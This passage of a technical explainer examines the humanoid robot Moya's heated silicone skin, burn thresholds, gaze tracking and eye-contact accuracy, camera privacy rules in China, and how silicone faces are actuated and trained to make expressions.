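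The worst case is a sensor in the wrong place. Suppose one controller heats the whole chest at 108 W/m², the right amount for bare skin at 34 °C, and the only sensor is on a bare patch near the neck. If someone lays a thick blanket over the lower chest, cutting the effective h there to 2 W/m²K, the sensor registers no change and the covered skin heats up towards 22 + 108/2 = 76 °C. Some heat would leak into the padding, so the skin would stay below that temperature, but it could still get far too hot.

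Touching a cold object can cause the same problem in reverse. Guo and colleagues held their pad at 33 °C in a 26 °C room and pressed it against several materials. Metal cooled the pad to 29 °C, and the pad recovered very slowly. Plastic cooled it to 31.6 °C, while cardboard and cloth cooled it by only 0.4 °C. If Moya's palm had one sensor and the robot picked up a cold drink can, the controller would turn up the heat for the entire palm, including the parts not touching the can.

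The remedy is to divide the skin into small zones, each with its own sensor and heater. This requires more wires, and using Bio-Skin pads would be expensive, at up to $2,000 each. A water circuit can work without a temperature sensor on the surface. Osawa and Kheddar (2020), in *A Soft Robotic Cover with Dual Thermal Display and Sensing Capabilities*, used this approach to estimate how much heat a person's touch added or removed. Their cover could detect contact while holding its temperature.

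### How hot is too hot?

Skin at 36 °C does not burn anyone, but a faulty heater could, depending on how long the contact lasts. ISO 13732-1, the international standard on touching hot surfaces, gives burn thresholds of 51 °C for one minute of contact with bare metal, 48 °C for ten minutes with any material, and 43 °C for eight hours or more. The 43 °C limit assumes that the hot surface touches less than a tenth of the body, and someone who falls asleep against a heated robot may have more contact than that.

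DroidUp's highest claimed temperature is 7 °C below the threshold for the longest contact. That margin is comfortable as long as the controller works, but many of the people Moya is meant for may not notice a controller failure. Older people and people with diabetes can have reduced feeling in their skin, and someone with limited mobility may not be able to pull away.

IEC 60601-1, the standard for medical equipment, also sets a limit of 43 °C for parts that touch a patient for ten minutes or longer, and requires the manufacturer to disclose temperatures above 41 °C. A sensible design for Moya would include a cut-out in each heated zone that disconnects the heater at around 41 °C without relying on software.

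A buyer could check much of this in an afternoon by measuring the face, both hands and the trunk with contact probes, at rest and after a long walk, then covering each heated area with a blanket for an hour and measuring again. Cheap thermal cameras are good for finding hot spots but too imprecise to confirm the claimed range. For example, the phone camera that Osawa and colleagues used has a stated precision of ±3 °C. A harder test is to unplug a sensor and see whether the heater turns off.

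### Why metal feels colder than silicone

A metal railing feels much colder than a rubber handle in the same room, even though both are at the same temperature. Metal draws heat out of the skin faster, and the nerves in a fingertip respond to the temperature of the skin around them.

The property that matters is thermal effusivity, which describes how readily a material exchanges heat with whatever touches it:

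e = √(kρc)

where k is thermal conductivity, ρ is density and c is specific heat, the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. With k = 0.16 W/mK and typical values for the rest, silicone rubber has an effusivity of √(0.16 × 1,100 × 1,300), or about 480 in SI units. Human skin is at about 1,200 and aluminium at about 22,000.

When two thick bodies touch, the surface between them jumps almost at once to a contact temperature T_c. The heat leaving the warmer body has to equal the heat entering the cooler one, and each flow is proportional to that body's effusivity times its temperature change. So e₁(T₁ − T_c) = e₂(T_c − T₂), which gives

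T_c = (e₁T₁ + e₂T₂) / (e₁ + e₂)

For a fingertip at 33 °C, the results are as follows.

| What the finger touches | Temperature of the object | Contact temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 22 °C | 22.6 °C |
| Unheated silicone | 22 °C | 29.9 °C |
| Heated silicone | 34 °C | 33.3 °C |
| Another person's skin | 34 °C | 33.5 °C |

Replacing a metal shell with silicone raises the contact temperature by 7.3 °C, and heating the silicone adds another 3.4 °C. About two thirds of the improvement over cold metal comes from the material, which uses no electricity. Heating is still worthwhile because people can easily feel a 3 °C drop at the fingertip, and it brings the silicone within a fraction of a degree of human skin.

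The formula holds only for the first few seconds. After that, the heat reaches the layers beneath, and blood flow warms the finger. An unheated silicone hand over soft padding also warms up while someone holds it, so a heater matters most in a handshake or the first moments of holding hands.

Effusivity also explains why burn limits for short contact depend on the material. Aluminium at 50 °C would bring the fingertip's surface to about 49 °C, while silicone at 50 °C would bring it to about 38 °C. The protection silicone gives disappears over several hours of contact, particularly if a heater keeps supplying energy.

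### Do people prefer a warm robot?

The most useful evidence on temperature comes from a study of PARO, a furry, seal-shaped companion robot common in elderly care. Borgstedt, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Integration of Thermal and Vibrotactile Feedback for Lifelike Touch*, wrapped an electric heating pad around the robot. Twenty junior researchers each held it on their laps for five minutes at each of four temperatures, then rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable the temperature was and how much it felt like a real animal's.

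| Surface temperature | Mean comfort | Mean realism |
|---|---|---|
| 28 °C (heater off) | 4.25 | 2.90 |
| 35 to 36 °C | 4.30 | 3.90 |
| 38 to 39 °C | 4.10 | 3.65 |
| 40 to 43 °C | 3.65 | 2.95 |

Mild warmth made the robot feel more realistic than no heating. No other difference between two settings was statistically significant, including in comfort. Eleven of the 20 participants found 38 to 39 °C close to too hot, which suggests that pleasant and excessive warmth are only a few degrees apart. Participants also wanted even heat, and Borgstedt and colleagues think that concentrating it in one area made the robot less believable. If DroidUp heats only Moya's face and hands, a person who touches a cold forearm may react similarly.

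These results fit the top of DroidUp's range well, but they come from a small group of young adults and an animal robot. Everyone also experienced the temperatures in the same order, from coolest to warmest, because the pad cooled too slowly to randomise it. Participants could probably guess what was changing, which may explain some of the effect.

Holding hands is closer to what visitors do with Moya. In *Can you hold my hand?* (2012), Nie, Park and colleagues randomly assigned 39 people to hold a warm robot hand, a cold one or none while watching a horror film clip. Warmth and hand-holding appeared to increase feelings of friendship and trust towards the robot, but with about 13 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Nie and colleagues also warned that a human-like touch from a mechanical-looking robot could put people off. Moya's human-like appearance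 might reduce that mismatch.

*Warming Technotouch up*, by Cappelletto, Galimberti and colleagues, describes a more precise version of this experiment. Twenty-eight young adults held hands with NAO, a small humanoid, whose hands were warmer than a person's, cooler, or the same temperature. An infrared camera recorded the participants' bodily responses. The description includes the hypothesis that warmth reduces stress and strengthens bonding, but no results.

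Hugs involve far more contact. *HuggieBot*, a research project on hugging robots, found over five user studies that people enjoy softness, warmth and a proper squeeze. The project began with the PR2, a large two-armed research robot with a metal exterior. Thirty people hugged it with no covering, with soft layers, and with the same layers plus a heated blanket, a heating pad and chemical warming packs. They significantly preferred the soft, warm robot to the hard, cold one, but softness could account for much of that preference. The project didn't test a hard, warm robot because the heating elements would have softened it.

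### The failed replications

New Atlas calls Moya's warm skin a clever move, arguing that people use temperature to relate to others and feel kinship. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from two experiments that psychologists Lawrence Williams and John Bargh published in 2008. In one, 41 people briefly held a cup of hot or iced coffee, and those who held the hot cup judged a stranger's personality to be warmer. In the other, 53 people held a hot or cold pad, and those with the hot pad more often chose a reward for a friend instead of themselves.

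Later studies did not replicate either result. In 2014 Dermot Lynott and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pads on 861 people at three sites and found no such effect. Christopher Chabris and colleagues repeated both experiments in 2019, with 128 and 177 people. The correlations between physical warmth and the outcome were −0.03 and 0.02, compared with 0.28 and 0.31 in the original work. In research closer to robotics, Willemse, Heylen and van Erp found in 2018 that warm touch devices for communicating at a distance did not increase social warmth either.

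These failures badly weaken the claim that a warm hand will make people think of Moya as kind or trustworthy. They also make the hand-holding study less convincing, since it rests on a similar idea and has a similarly small sample. They have much less bearing on whether warm silicone feels more like skin. Based on the contact temperatures, it should, and the PARO ratings also support this. The better argument for heating Moya is therefore that warmth removes an obvious sign that the robot is a machine when someone touches it.

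DroidUp could test the more ambitious claim fairly easily because it has several Moyas. It could heat one robot's hands, leave another's at room temperature, and let each visitor shake hands with both in random order, without waiting for a robot to cool. The two robots would need to look and behave alike, and the heating should be swapped between them for half the visitors. About 34 visitors would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in how much they trust each robot.

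## Seeing a person and meeting their gaze

Tangermann describes Moya's pupils turning to meet a reporter's eyes in the Shanghai Media Group video. Three separate programs could be involved, though coverage tends to treat this as one skill. Face detection finds a face in the camera image, and gaze control points the eyes at it. A robot can do both, and so hold eye contact with a stranger, without recognising anyone. Face recognition works out whose face it is, usually by converting it to a list of numbers and comparing that list with stored ones.

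The footage shows only the eye movement, which an operator or a stored sequence could produce. Werner cites public information that Moya tracks people and adjusts its gaze and head to follow them, so the claim covers detection and gaze control. The evidence for recognition is weakest, because Stuff writes that Moya can "recognise you thanks to AI" but gives no source.

A visitor's feeling of being watched would not show that Moya tracks faces either. *Perception Is All You Need* (2026) proposes robot faces based on the hollow-face illusion, in which people see a hollow mask as an ordinary face and its painted eyes seem to follow them around the room, without a camera or motor. That illusion does not explain the video, because Moya's pupils do move. But people also tend to assume that someone is looking at them when they can't see the eyes clearly, according to Hessels and Fang (2026) in *A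 visual perceptual perspective on gaze in social robotics*.

DroidUp could test tracking by having people step out from behind a screen at randomly chosen places. It could test recognition by mixing returning visitors with strangers and checking whom Moya greets by name.

Eye contact also depends on where the other person is looking. Admoni and Scassellati (2017) define mutual gaze as two parties looking at each other's eyes or face, so a robot that only finds faces cannot tell whether anyone is looking back. *Gaze Estimation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) evaluates off-the-shelf software for estimating where a person is looking, using two wide-angle cameras inside the head of a humanoid called NICO. DroidUp has not said whether Moya runs similar software.

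### Where the camera sits

New Atlas and TechRadar report that Moya has a camera behind its eyes, although TechRadar's subheading refers to cameras in the eyes. Stuff says the camera is between the eyes. It is unclear from these reports whether the camera turns with an eyeball or stays fixed in the head.

A camera inside the eyeball makes aiming the eye simple. The software turns the eye until the face is in the middle of the image, and the pupil then points at the face. If the motor slips, the next image shows the error. To turn the neck toward the person, however, the software also needs the angle of the eye when the camera took the picture.

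The image from a fixed camera doesn't show where the robot's eyes point, so the system needs a calibration that converts each position in the image into an eye angle. If a linkage later works loose, the eyes will miss their target and the camera image won't show the error. A fixed camera also needs a wide lens to cover the room, which leaves fewer pixels for each face. A camera in the eyeball can use a narrower lens and search by moving, though it may miss someone approaching from the side.

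Motion blur is worse with a camera in the eyeball than with one fixed in the head. Suppose a camera has 640 pixels across a 56° view, or about 10 pixels per degree. An eye turning at 300° per second moves 3° during a 10 ms exposure, which smears the image by about 30 pixels, a third of the width of a face 1 m away. The software would have to ignore images from the fastest part of the movement. With a fixed camera, a head turning at 50° per second smears the image by only about 5 pixels.

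Either design would be consistent with the press coverage. Blocking each of Moya's pupils in turn, and then the bridge of its nose, would show which of these locations the tracking depends on.

Moya may use other sensors to find its way. According to the press release that Tangermann quotes, Walker 3 uses cameras and lidar for "autonomous path planning and real-time obstacle avoidance". Silicone or clothing would block lidar, which needs a clear line of sight. DroidUp has not said whether Moya keeps all of these sensors, or where on its body they would have an unobstructed view.

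### From a face in the image to a turn of the eyes

Suppose the detector finds a face 90 pixels wide in an image from the same camera, whose focal length is about 600 pixels. The face is centred 120 pixels left of the middle, so its direction is arctan(120/600), or about 11° to the left. If the head is 15 cm wide, which is typical for an adult, its distance is 0.15 × 600/90 = 1 m. With the same assumed width, a child with a 13 cm head at that distance would seem to be 1.15 m away. Comparing where the face appears in images from two cameras gives the distance without assuming a head width.

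When there are several faces, the software has to choose one. It could score each person by how close they are, whether they are speaking and whether they are facing the robot. If two scores are nearly equal, Moya's gaze could flick back and forth, so a designer would normally set a minimum time between switches. The choice also affects the conversation, because a robot can pass on the turn to speak by shifting its gaze from one person to another, as Hessels and Fang note.

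The eyes and neck then share the movement. If a visitor is 30° to the left, a person's eyes typically get there first with a fast jump, or saccade. The head follows more slowly while the eyes rotate back by the same amount, so the gaze stays on the visitor. The head might end up turned 25° and the eyes 5°. In people, the vestibulo-ocular reflex keeps the view stable as the head moves, using motion sensors in the inner ear. A robot can use an inertial measurement unit or the neck encoders instead. If the neck turns at 50° per second and the eyes compensate 50 ms late, the gaze is off by 2.5° during the turn.

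Admoni and Scassellati leave this reflex out of their definition of social gaze because people don't normally notice it in others, but it may still matter for a robot. Hessels and Fang cite an experiment, by a team that included Fang, in which people were significantly more likely to feel that a robot was looking directly at them when it imitated the reflex. Conveying gaze doesn't require a moving neck, though. In *Virtual Reflections on a Dynamic 2D Eye Model Improve Spatial Reference Identification* (2024), participants could accurately judge where a face on a screen was looking even though its head never moved.

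*The impact of facial expression and communicative gaze of a humanoid robot* describes a working gaze controller for the research robot iCub. It controls six movements: three for the eyes (sideways, up and down, and convergence) and three for the neck. The software uses a face-detection program to aim the robot's gaze at the participant's eyes. If detection fails, the robot looks straight ahead at a preset height. That works for participants in a fixed chair, but in a hotel lobby, the same fallback could make Moya look over a child's head.

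People follow a moving target with smooth pursuit, a continuous eye movement that matches the target's speed. Someone walking past at 1 m/s, 1 m away, crosses the view at up to 57° per second. Human pursuit starts to fall behind at roughly half that speed, and the eyes catch up with small jumps called saccades. A few of these jumps would therefore look natural in Moya too.

Convergence turns both eyes inwards so that they point at the same spot. With pupils 6.5 cm apart, each eye has to turn in by 1.9° for a face 1 m away. If the eyes stay parallel, the robot seems to look through the person. The iCub study fixed the total convergence at 3.5°, which suits a face about 1.1 m away with that pupil spacing. A robot that people walk up to has to keep adjusting the angle as they get closer.

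### How accurate the gaze has to be

If a fixed camera sits 50 mm from the pupil and the software treats them as being in the same place, the eye misses a face 1 m away by arctan(0.05/1), or 2.9°. Delay can cause a larger error. If 150 ms pass between the exposure and the eye movement, a person crossing at 1 m/s at the same distance has moved 15 cm and is about 8.5° ahead of the gaze.

Both errors grow as people come closer. The distances below come from *SensHRPS* (2025), a study of how comfortable people feel near Ameca, a life-size humanoid with a silicone face.

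| Distance | Error from a 50 mm camera offset | Error from a 150 ms delay at 1 m/s | Inward turn needed in each eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 5.7° | 16.7° | 3.7° |
| 1.0 m | 2.9° | 8.5° | 1.9° |
| 1.5 m | 1.9° | 5.7° | 1.2° |
| 2.0 m | 1.4° | 4.3° | 0.9° |

People accept a range of gaze directions as direct, which psychologists describe as a cone. In *New task–new results?*, Linke and Horstmann (2024) measured this cone by having a real woman look at points beside each observer's face from 1.65 m away. The 18 observers' limits, the angles off direct gaze at which they said half the time that she was looking at them, averaged 3.3° and ranged from 1.4° to 5.5°. When the observers directed her gaze themselves until they started or stopped feeling looked at, the average limit was 5.2°.

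These limits are half the width of the cone, while other studies often give the full width. *How wide is the cone of direct gaze?* (Balsdon and Clifford, 2018) found a full width of 9.55°, or about 4.8° on each side, using a computer-generated face.

Many people would therefore miss an error of 2.9°, but the most sensitive would notice it. It is still worth correcting because, added to the 2.5° error from a late eye movement, it would exceed the average limit by either of Linke and Horstmann's methods. The software can also correct it easily once it has a rough distance to the person. Even if it mistakes a child at 1 m for an adult at 1.15 m, the remaining error is only 0.4°.

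In *Perception of direct gaze in a video-conference setting*, the cone of direct gaze was 8° high but only 5.2 to 6° wide. A camera offset from the pupils is therefore less likely to disrupt eye contact if it sits above or below them than if it sits to the side.

The 8.5° error from delay is much more serious. It exceeds the average limit by either method, and it may look even larger, since Balsdon and Clifford's participants judged averted gaze to be about twice as far off as it was. Software can reduce this error by estimating the person's speed and aiming at where they will be 150 ms later. But if the person stops suddenly, the eyes will briefly overshoot by the same 15 cm.

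The mechanism must also be precise. Rotating a 24 mm eyeball by 1° moves the pupil by only 0.2 mm, so half a millimetre of play in the linkage would let the gaze shift by about 2.4°. According to Hessels and Fang, people can notice an iris shift of less than 1 mm from 1 to 2 m away.

### How long to look

The best-known figure for comfortable eye contact is 3.3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds. It comes from *Pupil dilation as an index of preferred mutual gaze duration* (Binetti, Harrison and colleagues, 2016), which recruited 498 visitors to London's Science Museum and analysed results from 428 of them. Each watched 40 clips of an actor looking at the camera and judged whether the gaze was too long or too short for comfort. People preferred slightly shorter looks from actors they found threatening, which could matter for a robot that unsettles some viewers.

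However, participants were imagining a silent encounter with a stranger on public transport, and looks in conversation tend to be shorter. *Using dual eye tracking to uncover personal gaze patterns during social interaction* recorded four-minute conversations between people getting to know each other. Partners looked at each other's faces simultaneously about 60% of the time, in spells averaging 2.2 seconds, which implies gaps of about 1.5 seconds between spells.

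The proportions are very different in other settings. In *A dual mobile eye tracking study on natural eye contact*, 14 pairs spent only 12% of their time in mutual looks, even counting looks at the mouth. Moya therefore shouldn't follow a fixed percentage. Glancing away after two or three seconds is a sensible starting point, and a receptionist robot can look at a map or the counter when it mentions them. The visitor will also often look away first.

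People also react to a robot's gaze. In the second experiment in *Spectator to a Meeting of Minds* (Linnunsalo and Hietanen, 2026), 113 adults viewed the small humanoid NAO for three seconds at a time, with its head either facing them or turned 65° away. Direct gaze raised both skin conductance, a sign of arousal, and activity in the muscles used for smiling. The effect on skin conductance was about half as large as for a human's gaze in a separate experiment (0.24 against 0.47 on a standardised scale), while the effect on the smile muscles was nearly as large. NAO turns its whole head to look at someone, so these responses do not depend on finely controlled eyeballs.

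More eye contact isn't always better. *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026) cites a competitive game in which a robot's mutual gaze tended to slow people's decisions. A visitor choosing a train ticket might also decide more slowly if Moya keeps looking at them.

People may also look away when a robot's expression seems odd. In *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions*, Fujii, Wu and Minato (2026) recorded 24 conversations between 14 adults and Nikola, an android with a silicone face. Participants tended to look away from Nikola's eyes about one second after an expression they later rated as unfamiliar. The study is small and does not show that the expressions caused the shift, but it suggests that aiming Moya's eyes accurately will not be enough to keep people looking at the robot.

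### Testing for staring, lag and misaligned eyes

There is no generally accepted measure of a robot's eye contact, according to *Enhancing the Sense of Attention from an Assistance Mobile Robot*. Simple tests can still reveal the main failures.

Staring is the easiest gaze problem to measure. DroidUp could film Moya in five-minute conversations and time how long it looks at the visitor's face each time. Visitors could press a handheld button whenever the gaze became uncomfortable. If the presses mostly come after long looks, Moya needs to look away sooner. Blinks and brow movements should stay the same throughout, since they also affect how a steady gaze looks.

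To measure how far Moya's gaze lags behind a moving person, a camera could film both at 120 frames per second while the person walks at a steady 1 m/s along a line 1 m in front of the robot. The gaze should point straight ahead when the person is directly in front of the robot. If it gets there 18 frames later, the lag is 150 ms. The delay when the person starts walking is a less useful measure, because human eyes also take about 200 ms to react to an unexpected movement.

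Misaligned eyes may already be a problem. Three of the nine reader comments under New Atlas' article describe Moya as cross-eyed or joke that it could hold eye contact with two people at once. This is weak evidence, because eyes correctly converged on a nearby person can look crossed to a camera further away. But if a robot keeps its eyes set for a face at 0.5 m, each eye will point 1.9° too far inwards when the person is at 1 m.

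To check whether Moya's eyes converge on the same point, someone could cover one eye while the robot fixes its gaze on a target 1 m away. An observer at the same distance moves sideways until the uncovered eye seems to look straight at them, marks the spot, and repeats the test with the other eye covered. The two marks should be in nearly the same place. A gap of 5 cm means a convergence error of about 2.9°. Repeating the test at 0.5 and 2 m would show whether convergence adjusts with distance.

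### Cameras that look like eyes

According to TechRadar, DroidUp envisions robots like Moya working in train stations, banks, museums and shopping malls. People there may not realise that an eye contains a camera, and they cannot tell from Moya's gaze what it is recording. Hessels and Fang point out that a robot can look one way while its sensors pick up something else. A wide-angle camera fixed in the head could keep filming a queue while Moya looks down at the counter.

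China's rules on facial recognition, in force since 1 June 2025, allow organisations to install recognition equipment in public places only where public security requires it, and only with a conspicuous sign. The rules ban it inside private spaces such as hotel rooms and public toilets. An organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work. Face data must normally stay on the device unless the person gives separate consent or the law provides otherwise.

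A bank would therefore struggle to justify a Moya that recognises customers just to greet them by name. The rules concern technology that identifies individuals, so they probably don't cover detecting a face and looking at it. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, also covers equipment that only captures images in public places, with a similar public security test and the same requirement for a sign. Regulators would have to decide how either law's wording about "installing" equipment applies to a robot that walks around.

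A bank that wants only eye contact could turn off recognition and have Moya delete each image as soon as it has located the faces, because aiming the eyes requires only the faces' positions.

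## Moving a silicone face

Accurate eyes do little for a robot whose face stays still. DroidUp makes ambitious claims about Moya's face, and according to ITBear, the robot copies human microexpressions one to one. That would be strange in the psychological sense of the term, because a microexpression is a sign of an emotion that someone is trying to hide.

### What psychologists mean by a microexpression

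Haggard and Isaacs discovered microexpressions in 1966 while searching films of psychotherapy for nonverbal communication between patient and therapist. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* describes them as flashes that interrupted longer expressions and that viewers noticed mostly in slow motion. Three years later, Ekman and Friesen found the best-known case in a filmed interview with a psychiatric patient who wanted to convince her psychiatrist that she was no longer suicidal. According to *A Survey of Automatic Facial Micro-Expression Analysis*, she looked sad for two frames, about 1/12 of a second, before a longer false smile.

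Psychologists disagree about how long microexpressions last. The usual range is 40 to 200 ms, but there are at least six estimates, according to *Electrophysiological Evidence Reveals Differences between the Recognition of Microexpressions and Macroexpressions*. *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* calls the earlier limits arbitrary because nobody had measured how long the expressions last when people produce them. A commentary on *Electrophysiological Evidence* argues for an upper limit of half a second, citing a mock-crime experiment in which expressions of 200 ms or less were rare, while those of up to 400 or 500 ms were common enough to help separate liars from truth-tellers. Ordinary expressions last 0.5 to 4 seconds, according to *Macro- and Micro-Expressions Facial Datasets*.

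Moya has no suppressed emotion to reveal. A programmer could insert a 100 ms frown before a smile, but it would reflect only the programmer's choice. DroidUp uses "microexpression" loosely for subtle expressions, so it probably means that several parts of Moya's face can move slightly, together and at the right speed, which is still difficult to build.

### Action units and the 25 degrees of freedom

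Ekman and Friesen also created the standard vocabulary for facial movement, the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), in 1978. It divides expressions into action units, each the visible effect of one or more muscles. Action unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips and action unit 6 raises the cheeks. Together they make a happy smile. A trained coder scores each action unit from A (a trace) to E (the maximum). FACS describes how a face looks rather than what the person feels, so it suits robots as well as people.

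Action units and actuators don't correspond one to one. A single jaw motor can produce two action units, parting the lips and dropping the jaw, while a convincing smile needs several actuators on each side of the face.

The figure of 25 degrees of freedom in Moya's head still has no better source than da Costa's article, which also mentions "25 degrees of head freedom". That phrase could describe an angle, so the number may have originally meant something else. Still, 25 degrees of freedom is plausible. If Moya uses three for the neck and three for the eyeballs, 19 remain for the face, including the eyelids and jaw. The android Nikola has 29 in the same areas.

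### From a command to a smile

Suppose the software has to raise one corner of the mouth by 3 mm for a slight smile. One way is to pull the skin with a cord, as in Eva, a face robot from Columbia University. *Smile Like You Mean It* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes small servos, motors that turn to a commanded angle, at the back of Eva's skull. Each pulls a nylon cord that runs through a plastic tube to the front of the skull and attaches to a piece of fabric on the inside of the skin. If the cord is on a 10 mm arm, the motor has to turn about 17° to pull it 3 mm. When the motor turns back, the stretched silicone returns the mouth to its resting position.

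A cord can only pull, but lips have to push outwards to make a "w". Columbia's later robot uses rigid linkages, which can both push and pull. Linkages are precise, but they have to fit close to the skin, where there is little space. Several recent heads therefore combine linkages with cords. Two examples are *Morpheus* (2025), which has 33 actuators, and the head in *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling* (2026), which has 29 degrees of freedom, 14 of them for the mouth.

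DroidUp has not disclosed which method Moya uses to move its face. Moya is unlikely to use compressed air, which moves Nikola's face quietly and smoothly, because Nikola's compressor and valves sit outside the robot. Nikola's head also weighs 4.6 kg, about a seventh of Moya's total weight.

The skin can hide facial movements even when the mechanism beneath it works. Kaneko, Yoshimura and colleagues built a face with 65 artificial muscles based on anatomical data and pulled the muscles' wires by hand (*A Face Robot which Imitates Human Musculoskeletal Skin System*, 2026). The face produced 40 of the 47 target action units without skin, but only 30 with silicone skin attached.

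The ten losses had mechanical causes. Three eye-closing movements failed because the muscle around the eye gripped the skin too weakly, and three jaw movements failed because the jaw hit the tubes carrying the wires. Three more failed because the tongue was too short to leave the mouth, and the last needed neck skin, which the robot lacked. Of the seven action units that failed even without skin, three involved puffing or sucking in the cheeks, which takes air pressure.

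The skin also helped. Raising the upper lip produced a fold from the nose to the corner of the mouth, and other movements wrinkled the nose and made the chin bulge. These details make a face look less like a mask, and no motor has to create them directly. Kaneko and colleagues counted a movement as a success if they could clearly see it, so their count of 30 action units is not equivalent to 30 scores from a certified coder.

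### Why the same command gives different results

A motor directly controls only the position of an anchor point, and the movement spreads from there across the visible surface. How far it spreads depends on the skin's stiffness and its friction against the skull, according to *Identification and Evaluation of the Face System of a Child Android Robot*. The skin's thickness and elasticity can also change during fabrication, according to *Comparison Between the Facial Flow Lines of Androids and Humans*, so two heads from the same mould may smile differently.

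Thicker silicone skin is harder to stretch and much harder to bend. A strip of soft silicone 40 mm long, 30 mm wide and 2 mm thick, with a stiffness of 0.1 MPa, takes about 0.45 N to stretch by 3 mm. Doubling the thickness to 4 mm raises the force to 0.9 N, which a small motor can easily supply, but makes the strip eight times as resistant to bending. Thick skin can therefore follow a broad smile but may not form a fine wrinkle.

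The effect of pulling the corner of the mouth also depends on the face's starting position. If the jaw is already open, the cheek skin is taut, and the same pull will change the face differently. Stiff heating films would complicate this further.

Silicone also softens after a large stretch, so it then needs less force to reach any length up to the previous maximum. *Polyisobutylene and Silicone in Warm Edge Glazing Systems* explains this softening, called the Mullins effect, in window sealant. *A Comprehensive Experimental, Simulation, and Characterization Mechanical Analysis of Ecoflex* found it in a much softer silicone at extreme stretches. A face stretches far less, so the effect should be smaller. But if the skin near an anchor softens, a 3 mm pull could move the rest of the cheek less than when the face was new.

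DroidUp could reduce these problems by moving each new face through its full range before calibrating it, then recalibrating as the skin, glue and any cords age. Moya's interchangeable appearance adds to this work because each face design needs its own calibration.

### Moving 3 mm in a fifth of a second

A mouth corner that rises 3 mm and returns within 200 ms travels 6 mm in 0.2 s, an average of 30 mm/s. Its peak speed is higher because it has to stop and reverse at the top. If the motion follows a smooth cosine curve, the peak is π/2 times the average, or about 47 mm/s.

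| Time to rise and return | Average speed | Peak speed | Peak motor speed with a 10 mm arm | Frames at 30 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 12 mm/s | 19 mm/s | 108° per second | 15 |
| 200 ms | 30 mm/s | 47 mm/s | 270° per second | 6 |
| 100 ms | 60 mm/s | 94 mm/s | 540° per second | 3 |
| 40 ms | 150 mm/s | 236 mm/s | 1,350° per second | About 1 |

A small hobby servo typically turns at up to about 600° per second without a load. That would be fast enough for the 200 ms movement, marginal for the 100 ms one and too slow for the 40 ms one. A longer arm would lower the required motor speed but also reduce the pulling force. Slack matters more in small movements, since half a millimetre of slack removes a sixth of a 3 mm smile.

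Software also has to update the motor's target often enough. At 15 updates per second, a 200 ms movement has only three positions and will probably look jerky, while at 60 updates per second it has 12.

The same speeds are also difficult for a camera to measure. At 30 frames per second, each end of the movement can fall anywhere between two frames, so a measured duration of 200 ms could be wrong by up to 33 ms. Resolution is also a limit, because with a focal length of 600 pixels, as in the earlier gaze example, a 3 mm movement of the corner of the mouth on a face 1 m away covers 1.8 pixels. If Moya has a camera like that, it will miss most of its visitors' real microexpressions.

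### Posing, copying and learning

The oldest way to control a robot's face is to set each expression by hand. *Can a Humanoid Face be Expressive?* describes FACE, an android with 32 servos, whose designers used an editor and action units to create six basic expressions. Hand-set expressions are predictable, and a hotel could approve every one before Moya uses it. However, they take a long time to make, and visitors will soon notice the same smile repeating. Software can do part of the tuning. *Optimizing Facial Expressions of an Android Robot Effectively* (2023) describes tuning the android Nikola's expressions with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one.

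Copying a performer is quicker and preserves more of a face's natural variation. *Sophia-in-Audition* (2024) compares the two approaches on Hanson Robotics' humanoid Sophia. It also reports that Sophia's actuators cannot fully match the subtle, continuous motion of a human face. Copying has another drawback for a robot receptionist, because someone has to perform the expressions.

A robot also has different proportions from the person it copies. Chen and colleagues handled this in Eva by rescaling the position of each facial landmark, such as the corner of the mouth:

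L_R = (L_H − H_min)(R_max − R_min) / (H_max − H_min) + R_min

L_H is the landmark's position on the person, and L_R is its target position on the robot. H and R with their subscripts are the limits of the person's and the robot's ranges. If a person's mouth corner can rise 12 mm and the robot's can rise only 6 mm, an 8 mm rise on the person becomes a 4 mm rise on the robot.

A learned controller then has to find the motor commands that produce the target face. Eva learned through "motor babbling": it made 16,000 random faces in front of a camera while a computer stored each image with its motor settings. One neural network learned to turn landmarks into a picture of Eva making the expression, and another learned to turn that picture into motor commands. Nobody had to label the images or model the skin. Eva could respond to a new expression within 180 ms, nearly the full length of a 200 ms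 microexpression.

Eva's control was still coarse, because each of its ten facial motors had only five positions. *Facially expressive humanoid robotic face* (Faraj, Selamet and colleagues, 2020) gives the earlier Eva's maximum skin displacement as 15 mm. If a motor covers that range in four equal steps, each step moves the skin by almost 4 mm, which is more than it moves in the entire slight smile described above.

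Columbia's next robot, Emo, addressed the delay by predicting a person's smile from small early changes in their face, since copying a smile after it appears can look insincere. In *Human-robot facial coexpression* (2024), Emo predicted the smile about 839 ms before it appeared, early enough to smile at the same time as the person. Emo has 26 actuators and a silicone skin attached with magnets, and it learned to control its face by moving it randomly for a few hours, according to Evarts (2024), in *Robot, can you say ‘Cheese’?* If Moya used this method, a wrong prediction might make it smile at someone who was about to cry.

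### Learned faces in 2026

The Columbia laboratory turned to speech in January 2026. *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot mouth with ten degrees of freedom. To prepare a sentence, the software converts text to audio and generates a video of the robot's own face saying it. One neural network compresses each frame into 16 numbers, and another converts those numbers into motor commands, using the previous commands to avoid jitter.

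The researchers compared the robot's lips with the generated video in this compressed form. The mean error over three test passages was 0.012 to 0.014. Opening the jaw in proportion to the loudness of the voice, a common shortcut, gave errors of 0.63 to 0.83, worse than choosing random mouth positions from the training data. Shifting the learned movement by one frame (33 ms) raised its error to about 0.05.

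These figures measure how well the robot copied its target, which may itself be unnatural. Human opinion was more divided, with the learned method receiving 62.5% of preferences in a survey that compared it with the loudness method and a simple image-matching method. The system also worked in 11 languages with similar errors. Training added a penalty for lips that failed to close on "b", "p" and "m", but Hod Lipson, the laboratory's director, said in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026) that "B" and "W" remained particularly difficult.

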